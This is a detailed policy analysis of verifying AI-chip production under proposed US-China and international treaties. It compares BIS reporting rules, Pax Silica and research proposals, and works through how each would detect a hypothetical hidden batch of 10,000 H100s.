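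None of these cases involved a secret fab making AI chips. The trade group knew about Huawei's plants while some were still under construction, the phone processor came from a well-known manufacturer, and the EUV prototype had not yet made any chips when James wrote about it. An undiscovered fab would not be on this list, but these cases suggest that outsiders would probably hear of a secret fab before it produced much, and that they are more likely to be wrong about what a known fab is making.

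The word "frontier" also limits the claim. A state that wanted to break a low limit would not need the best chips. Suppose each wafer carries 63 dies, as an H100 wafer does, half the dies work, and each working chip is half as fast as an H100. A plant processing 1,000 wafers a month, one-sixtieth of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026, would then produce the equivalent of nearly 16,000 H100s a month.

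However, such a plant could not shrink in proportion to its output, because even a single wafer needs hundreds of steps on many kinds of machine. A lower limit helps a secret fab mainly by making older and simpler chips good enough, which is how fab controls weaken in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. They add that a secret fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so the search for hidden chips would fail before the fab controls did. They recommend tracking chip-making machines as well as chips, which MIRI's draft would do, including for sales within a country.

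### How long governments can wait

If limits become harder to enforce every year, a treaty's start date matters as much as its text. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A way to make AI chips without huge factories could change this, but chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

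Training spread over many small unmonitored sites also weakens any limit on training, as MIRI notes in a summary of its 2026 research.

Production monitoring would help least if somebody trained a dangerous model before the treaty began. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it, fewer than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, so inspectors would have to monitor what small clusters were doing. They could not learn this by counting new chips at the factory.

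The computing power used in training is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Ansari points out that a model can perform better if it uses more computing power on each answer, which limits on training do not count, and quotes the researcher Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail". Barnett replies in part that if dangerous ability also takes a great deal of computing power when the model is producing answers, only large clusters could supply it, and those would already be monitored. In that case, control over chip production would matter more than the training threshold.

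Barnett finds no measurable "point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early. A critic could object that, without a threshold, this argument would justify acting at any date, even decades too soon. How serious that objection is depends on how burdensome early action would be. Barnett's recommendations do not halt AI development, and several, such as better tracking of existing chips, would help enforce export controls anyway.

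The advice on factories has bigger drawbacks. Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to let chip-making machines go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but they are also a main reason China is developing its own machines and building a second supply chain. Keeping the number of fabs small for a few years could leave inspectors with more toolmakers to monitor and a Chinese government with less reason to cooperate.

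Barnett also urges the United States and China to start sharing the locations of their major data centers and information about what their AI systems can do. Within each country, developers would have to report their hardware stockpiles, their models' abilities and any incidents. None of this requires a treaty, and the information would give inspectors a baseline if governments later agreed on one.

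## What governments already require, and the proposals of late 2026

Chip factories already report some of their output to the US government under a rule that the Commerce Department introduced in 2025 to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through other firms. This rule is the closest one in force to the declarations that the treaty drafts describe. It also includes a working legal test for which chips are covered, which the drafts mostly leave to unwritten annexes.

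### How a chip comes under the American rule

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

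A fab or packaging company must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface. That includes nearly all current phone and PC processors. The controlled category, 3A090.a, is much narrower. It covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30 percent of the H100's, and some slower chips with high performance for their area.

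A legal summary on Mondaq lists three ways to overcome the presumption. First, a designer that BIS has approved or authorized can attest that its chip falls below the performance limits. The other two ways require the packaged chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list does it. Whoever packages the chip estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process and adding up the results.

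The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. At that density, a phone processor of 100 square millimeters has about 10 billion transistors, well below the 30 billion threshold. A chip reaches the threshold at about 305 square millimeters.

This test would suit a treaty annex because an inspector needs to know only the manufacturing process and the size of the dies, not the chip's design or the software it will run. Counting transistors across the whole package also stops designers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large chip into several small dies. But the test would catch large PC processors and gaming cards, which is why BIS lets trusted designers vouch for their products. Designers could also stay just below the threshold of 30 billion transistors, three-eighths of an H100's count, and sell more chips.

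The January 2025 text let the transistor limit for chips without HBM rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation. In a treaty, the same allowance would help Huawei, since many of its AI chips probably use memory slower than HBM.

### What the fabs report

The reporting duty is in section 743.9 of BIS's export regulations, *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators” producing “applicable advanced logic integrated circuits”*. A front-end fabricator is a company that runs a fab. The duty can apply to TSMC in Taiwan because American export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

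Each quarter, the fab emails BIS a report on the controlled chips it has made for each "authorized" designer. The report lists the designer, its products and the number of chips sold, and includes a form on how the fab vetted the customer. Reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, and the latest, for August to October 2026, were due on November 30. A chip sold on November 1 does not have to be reported until March 2, 2027, so BIS can use the reports to reconstruct a pattern of orders but not to stop a shipment.

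The reports leave out most of the world's AI chips. Fabs don't have to report sales to designers on BIS's approved list, and the list published with the January 2025 rule includes Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon. Authorized status was at first open to designers based in Taiwan and in countries friendly to the United States. Since April 13, 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a designer loses that status 180 days after it applies to join the approved list. Fabs therefore now have to report mainly their sales to companies waiting for a decision.

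That is sensible for BIS, which is looking for front companies and already knows who Nvidia is. A treaty body would need almost the opposite, because the large designers' chips make up most of the total:

| What a wafer balance needs | What the American reports contain |
|---|---|
| Wafers started and scrapped | Nothing |
| Working and rejected dies | Only the number of chips sold |
| Output for the largest designers | Nothing, if BIS has approved them |
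| Output of Chinese fabs for Chinese designers | Nothing |
| A way to identify each chip later | Product names and models, but no serial numbers |

The US government could close part of this gap by ending the exemption for approved designers and asking for wafer counts, which fabs already keep. The larger difference is that only the US government sees the reports, and China would have no reason to believe an American summary of them.

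The reporting duty still appears to be in force. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changed several neighboring provisions, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to section 743.9. It is less clear how strictly BIS enforces the duty. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called for enforcement of a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers, which is probably this one.

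### The rule of November 2026

The November rule makes the presumption harder to overcome. If a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the location of the designer or its parent company now determines whether the fab or packaging company can rely on a transistor count. The Korean newspaper *ETNews* reported the effect on Korean chip companies in Lee (2026), *US closes AI chip "fast track" through Southeast Asia*. The US government wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, but Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms may lose orders from genuine designers in those countries.

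Most of the rule concerns what happens to chips after they are made. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries. Exporters now need a license to supply covered chips to a data center if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centers count together toward this threshold. Operators already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

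The American line of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, which is 47 times MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster. At the H100 speed Shavit uses, a customer just below the line could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft would ban training, in 15 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 21 years. The line would therefore stop frontier training runs but still allow customers to train models that MIRI considers too dangerous to permit.

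The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still change the details.

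### Pax Silica

The United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries focused on the chip supply chain, in December 2025. Seven countries signed a declaration at the launch, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026. Ten more countries signed at a second summit in June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the total had reached 25 by August.

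The Pax Silica declaration is a statement of shared aims, unlike declarations under an arms-control treaty, which list factories and output. Signatories agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, so that they depend less on suppliers who might cut them off. According to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, the text calls reliable supply chains indispensable to the signatories' economic security and AI a force for long-term prosperity. The declaration does not set up inspections of chip production, require a count of chips or limit output.

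The initiative's aims conflict with a production cap. ITIF lists expanding "trusted production capacity" among its goals, and more plants in more countries would give inspectors more sites to cover, the opposite of what Barnett recommends. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August, is also hard to reconcile with a cap. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

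Pax Silica's members would still be useful to a treaty. South Korea has the two largest HBM makers, and Japan supplies many of the materials and machines that fabs need. The Netherlands, home of ASML, took part in the launch but was not one of the seven signatories. The EU has since joined (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). These governments could share sales records for chip-making machines without waiting for a global agreement. They could not send an inspector to SMIC, because China is outside the group, which was formed mainly because of China.

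Membership doesn't guarantee trust either. Singapore was among the first signatories, but eleven months later the United States put it on the list of countries where chips are likely to be diverted. If the United States doubts a close partner's controls, it would probably want much more than paperwork from China.

### Two proposals from November

Outside government, researchers continued to work on agreements that would include China. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). Its 12 authors include American and Chinese scholars. Most earlier verification studies came from American or British institutions, so this is a rare case of Chinese researchers helping to choose the methods others might use to check China.

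The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how a broad goal for AI can become a concrete claim that the other side can check. In a chip treaty, for example, the goal that China will not build up a dangerous stock of chips could become the claim that a given plant shipped no more than 50,000 AI chips last quarter, which an inspector could test against wafer starts and HBM deliveries.

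Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. In this field, oversight usually means people examining records and sites, and proof means mathematical evidence that a computer performed the stated work. The infrastructure approach comes closest to chip production, since AI infrastructure consists largely of chips and the buildings that house them. But the abstract presents it as a way to check AI safety commitments and mentions neither chip factories nor limits on their output. Any method that relies on hardware would still need something like Shavit's directory. Shih and colleagues add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing with public authorities and industry.

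Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, law professors at American universities, published their proposal in two parts on the law and policy site Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. People who describe AI as a race usually assume instead that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

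The dispute comes down to four outcomes. Let R be the value to one country when both hold back, T when it races alone, S when it holds back and the other races, and P when both race. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, T is greater than R and the left side is never positive. Restraint is then irrational at any level of trust, as long as holding back alone is also worse than racing together. If a government believes instead that nobody could control a superintelligence, as Aguirre argues, T falls below R and restraint becomes rational once p is high enough.

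Suppose R is 10, T is 6, P is 2 and S is −6. The country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other side will do so is above two-thirds. If inspectors counted chips at the factories, a country that held back would learn of a violation early enough to respond. If this raised S from −6 to 0, the required probability would fall to one-third. Factory monitoring would therefore help by making cheating less likely and by reducing the harm to the country that was cheated. It would not persuade a government to hold back if that government thinks T is greater than R.

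The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. It focuses on the companies that build and release models, which they do after the chips have left the factory. Audits of those companies would also depend on a chip count from another source.

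### Where the official talks stand

Washington and Beijing are talking about AI, but not about counting chips. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to begin government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communication.

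Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that what the administration calls a dialogue on "superintelligence" would include both the direct channel for alerts and exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. An alert channel lets one government warn the other that something has gone wrong, but it does not let either ask how many chips a factory has made.

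Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new BIS rule took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chips were mainly a source of dispute between the two countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved.

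The only new AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, in which he also called the American lead in AI the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. That is close to saying that the payoff from defecting (T) is greater than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). Neither side has described how to verify the military commitment, which would be much harder to check than a chip count because it concerns how commanders use software.

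Bessent also said that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China may buy, under license, and that Chinese companies have ordered few while China builds its own supply chain. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100. If Bessent is right about the orders, access to foreign chips may be a weaker reward for joining a treaty than MIRI's drafters assumed, though their agreement would offer China the newest chips, not just the H200. The agreement would also require a Council on which each government could veto the other, a much larger commitment than an alert channel.

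Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unresolved issues from their Shenzhen meeting are import duties and the fate of a tariff truce.

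## The same chips and the same violation under each proposal

Governments have not begun to negotiate over chip counts, so every design for one comes from researchers or campaigners. Koopmanschap and Barten recorded which measures eight of these designs contain. The table below uses their findings, corrected against the proposals, and adds three designs from 2023 that they did not assess.

| Proposal | Facilities monitored | Covered chip | Production cap | Inspector | Penalty |
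|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Fabs, then every holder up to the final owner | Data-center AI chips, not gaming cards | No | Consortium of governments | None for states |
| Baker (2023) | Fabs, data centers, storage sites, destruction plants | Most advanced AI chips, exact line open | No | International organization | None |
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | Large concentrations of hardware, no fabs | Powerful chips able to build a system above 10²¹ FLOP | No | Open until states negotiate a protocol | Report to the UN Security Council |
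| *A Narrow Path* | Data centers, through a chip registry | Clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | No | National regulators | Refused licence, shutdown order |
| Aguirre | Chip production and data centers, no fab inspections | Clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | No | National regulators, later an agency like the IAEA | Liability and criminal charges |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Fabs, their suppliers, data centers | For a working group to decide | Yes, no figure | National regulators with international teams | Fines, lost licence, closure |
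| Wasil and colleagues | Fabs, data centers, AI developers | Depends on the agreement | No | National or international inspectors | Left to future work |
| Scher and Thiergart | Fabs, chip supply chain, data centers | Probably the American export definition | No | International inspectors | Outside the study's scope |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Chips from manufacture to destruction | High-end AI chips | No | Preferably an international body | Graded responses, up to partial penalties |
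| Harack and colleagues | Mainly data centers, also fabs | Depends on the agreement | No | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| MIRI | HBM plants, fabs, testing, packaging, assembly | GPUs, TPUs and similar chips, details in an annex | Optional | Member states, coordinated by the treaty body | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force |

Koopmanschap and Barten mark a proposal as having a given kind of measure if it contains at least one, however weak. For example, Al Ramiah and colleagues' quotas and MIRI's optional limit get the same mark for a production cap.

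Other marks are missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues get none for fab inspections, a chip registry or the detection of illegal trade, although they would send inspectors on surprise visits to fabs, record the serial number of every finished chip in a central database, and have customs officers seize undeclared hardware. Wasil and colleagues get a mark for fab inspections but none for production tracking, even though they want inspectors to establish how many chips a fab makes. MIRI's draft gets a mark for tracking but not for inspections. That is fair for the current draft because its annex is unwritten, and negotiators could require resident inspectors or nothing stronger than a review of suppliers' records.

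After these corrections, at least six of the eleven designs put people or cameras inside fabs, and only two include a cap. At least four of those six specify no penalty for a state that cheats.

### Four chips under each definition

One proposal's rules can cover a chip that another's do not. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, cutting its speed to comply with American export rules but giving it more memory than the H100. The Ascend 950DT is one of Huawei's newest AI chips, and the GeForce RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card. The speeds and memory sizes in the table come from Nvidia's and Huawei's specifications.

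| | H100 | H20 | Ascend 950DT | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,824 | 2,368 | 8,000 | 6,704 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 | 144 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Chips needed to exceed MIRI's computing limit | 17 | 107 | 32 | 38 |
| Chips needed to exceed MIRI's memory limit | 17 | 14 | 9 | 41 |
| Chips needed for a licence under *A Narrow Path* | about 100 | about 680 | 200 | about 240 |
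| Chips needed for Aguirre's permission rule | about 1,000 | about 6,800 | 2,000 | about 2,400 |

MIRI's two limits differ most for the H20. Under the computing limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without declaring any. The memory limit reduces that to 13, which together calculate about as fast as two H100s. A university with two eight-chip H20 servers would therefore have to declare them, while one with two eight-chip H100 servers, which are more than six times as fast, would not.

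The memory limit targets networks of small hidden clusters. Each group of chips in such a network holds its own copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model. On their own, 13 H20s running at half their 8-bit speed would need more than 16 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit most affects people who only run models, because they tend to buy chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. It also reduces the number of undeclared H200s allowed, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, from 16 to nine.

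Chinese negotiators would have a reason to prefer the computing limit. The memory limit lets an owner keep sixteen H100s undeclared but only eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which together have about as much computing power as four H100s. The drafters clearly mean to cover Huawei's products, since their examples of covered clusters include CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system with 384 older Ascend chips.

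Gaming cards are the hardest case. MIRI's definition covers all GPUs, so 38 RTX 5090s in one building would form a covered cluster, and a large gaming café could own that many. The café would have to register with the treaty body and accept monitoring unless the annex exempted gaming cards.

Shavit excludes gaming cards, including the RTX 5090's predecessor, the RTX 4090, because the connections between them are slower than those between data-center chips. That reason is weaker than it was in 2023. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind researchers who trained large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips and got comparable results. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave gaming cards out of their analysis, but expect progress in hardware and training methods to let the cards do more AI work.

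All four chips arguably qualify under Miotti's 2023 treaty, which sets no time limit for reaching 10²¹ FLOP. Even a single H20, the slowest of the four, would reach that total in 78 days at its 16-bit speed. The treaty measures operations on 32-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 performs about 105 trillion of these a second and the H100 only 67 trillion, so the gaming card would appear more dangerous by that measure.

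The measures that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest to their working group rank the same chips differently. The H20 ranks above the H100 by memory bandwidth but below it by computing density (TPP per square millimeter of silicon), on which the H100 scores about 19, the RTX 5090 about nine and the H20 about three. The group's choice of measure would decide the H20's status. MLPerf scores, which the paper also suggests, would avoid this problem only for chips whose makers run the tests.

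Scher and Thiergart point to the American export controls as a model for separating AI chips from others. The main American threshold, a TPP of 4,800, covers the gaming card but not the H20.

Most of these distinctions can't be seen inside a fab. Nvidia makes the H100 and the H20 from the same die and disables part of the circuitry for the H20, so an inspector can't tell from a wafer which product it will become. If a treaty covered the H100 and exempted the H20, a manufacturer could report H100 dies as H20 dies, and inspectors would have to follow every die through testing and packaging to disprove the report. A limit based on transistor count, which American rules use for some chips, would cover both.

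### Ten thousand undeclared chips

Suppose a fab in a member country makes enough unreported H100 dies for 10,000 working chips. At 63 dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield, this takes about 227 extra wafers. A packaging plant under the same government joins the dies to 800,000 gigabytes of HBM, and trucks take the finished chips to an unlisted building. Running together at the speed Shavit gives for the H100, the chips perform 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and draw about 10 megawatts.

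| Proposal | Who would notice | By what evidence | How soon | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Monitors at the fab | Video of key machines, a count of chips | Not defined for fabs; the 30-day target covers training runs | The last holder is responsible; penalty not defined |
| Baker (2023) | Permanent monitors at the fab | Machine instruments, material purchases, searches at the gates | As the chips leave, if the searches work | Not defined |
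| Miotti's treaty (2023) | Nobody at the fab; perhaps foreign intelligence later | Signs of a "large concentration" of hardware, a term not defined | Not defined | Negotiation, then the Security Council |
| *A Narrow Path* | Regulators or foreign agencies, after installation | Satellite and aerial images, electricity records | Once the site is visible | Shutdown order |
| Aguirre | The remote "governor" | A request for permission from unregistered chips | When the cluster starts | The chips stop; the company may be liable |
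| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National regulators and international teams | Fab logs compared with the registry, customs papers and buyers' records | Not defined; no interval between audits | Fines, lost licence or closure; action against a government not defined |
| Wasil and colleagues | Fab inspectors, customs and financial analysts | Output figures, trade records, unusual payments | Before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage; no deadline | Not defined |
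| Scher and Thiergart | Fab inspectors or an employee | Inventory audits, interviews | During production, if monitoring is continuous | Not defined |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Employees or intelligence agencies | Reports from staff, interviews, spying | Whenever someone talks | Questions, closer checks, partial penalties |
| Harack and colleagues | Fab inspectors | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
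| MIRI | Member states' monitors | Not defined; left to an annex | "Immediately" for tracking new chips; method not defined | More monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions, if both founders agree |

The time available to respond depends on the training limit. The hidden cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both MIRI's proposal and Miotti's treaty, in 28 hours. It would take 12 days to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, and just over three years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan.

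Nobody could find an unlisted building and act within 28 hours, so under a treaty with the lowest limit, monitors have to catch the chips before they leave the factory. They have up to 16 weeks from when the fab starts the wafers, and about eight from the start of packaging. MIRI combines its low limit with factory monitoring. Miotti's treaty has the same limit but no factory monitoring, which is the weakest combination. *A Narrow Path* also has no factory monitoring, but in three years monitors would have a real chance of finding the chips through satellite images and electricity records, at least if the owner kept them together. A 10,000-chip cluster would also break the plan's licensing rule as soon as it ran without permission.

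The evidence at the fab would be weak. If the fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, 10,000 hidden dies amount to 1.6 percentage points of one month's yield, or about 0.13 points a month if the managers spread them over a year. Yields vary by more than that even when nobody is cheating, so inspectors who compare declared output with actual output need a rule on how large a gap to ignore. Neither MIRI nor Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one. Baker came closest in 2023, taking 10,000 chips working for a year as the smallest serious violation. By that measure, the violation at this fab would be exactly at the edge of what the inspections aim to detect.

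Paperwork would help less than the inspectors' own counts. The digital ledger that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would not show a batch that the manager never logged. Their audits would also check customs papers and large cloud companies' purchases, but the hidden chips would appear in neither if they stayed in the country and went to a secret buyer. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in two of their own methods. Customs analysis misses chips made locally, and shell companies can hide payments.

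HBM is probably the best clue in a country that imports it. Of these proposals, MIRI's is the most explicit about monitoring HBM plants directly. An inspector in South Korea might find that 800,000 gigabytes of HBM went to a packaging plant whose declared output did not require it.

#### If the chips were on a list

The result would be very different if the fab had registered the 10,000 chips and someone had diverted them afterwards. The diverted chips would make up about 0.05 percent of a world stock of 20 million. Shavit's proposed staff of 232 inspectors would check about 4,460 chips a week, so they would have an 89 percent chance of selecting at least one diverted chip in the first week and would soon find more.

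A chance discovery also proves more if there is a list of chips. Suppose police raiding a warehouse for some other reason find a dozen of the hidden H100s. Their serial numbers would be missing from Shavit's directory or from the registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, which would be evidence that a fab failed to report the chips, and the numbers might help identify the fab. Under MIRI's draft, the owner would not have to declare twelve H100s because they are below the limit. Police could connect the chips to the fab only if the treaty body had kept serial numbers from the factory, and Article VI does not specify whether it would. A cheater could therefore split the 10,000 chips into 625 groups of sixteen, each of which would look lawful by itself.

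#### Chips that refuse to run

Aguirre's plan might stop the violation even if nobody noticed the missing dies. The chips would have built-in controls, and a fast cluster of 10,000 is ten times above the level that requires regular permission from the remote governor. If the company that sold the chips acts as governor, a government could order it to grant permission. If several governments share the role, a government that wanted to license the undeclared chips would have to explain why.

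This protection depends on the fab printing the controls correctly. A fab that only runs extra wafers with the approved mask will reproduce the controls automatically. But a government willing to alter the mask, or to attack the finished chips in a laboratory, could remove them, and inspectors could not check for tampering on chips they did not know existed.

#### After the discovery

Suppose the plant is in South Korea and American intelligence learns of the scheme in the week packaging begins. Under MIRI's draft, China could veto an inspection. But if the Executive Council approved the visit at once, inspectors could be inside the plant within six days, even if the United States first waited for South Korea's explanation. About seven weeks would remain before the chips shipped, so the inspectors would probably find them.

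The punishment for a proven violation would differ between proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would punish mainly the manufacturer, but also suggest restricting firmware updates, cloud services, and electricity or internet connections for owners who break the custody rules. A state-owned fab acting on government orders would have little to fear from its own country's regulator.

The penalties in MIRI's draft fall mainly on governments. The draft requires members to punish researchers who break its research bans, but Article VI does not similarly require them to punish chip manufacturers. The managers who hid the dies would face whatever penalties South Korean law provided.
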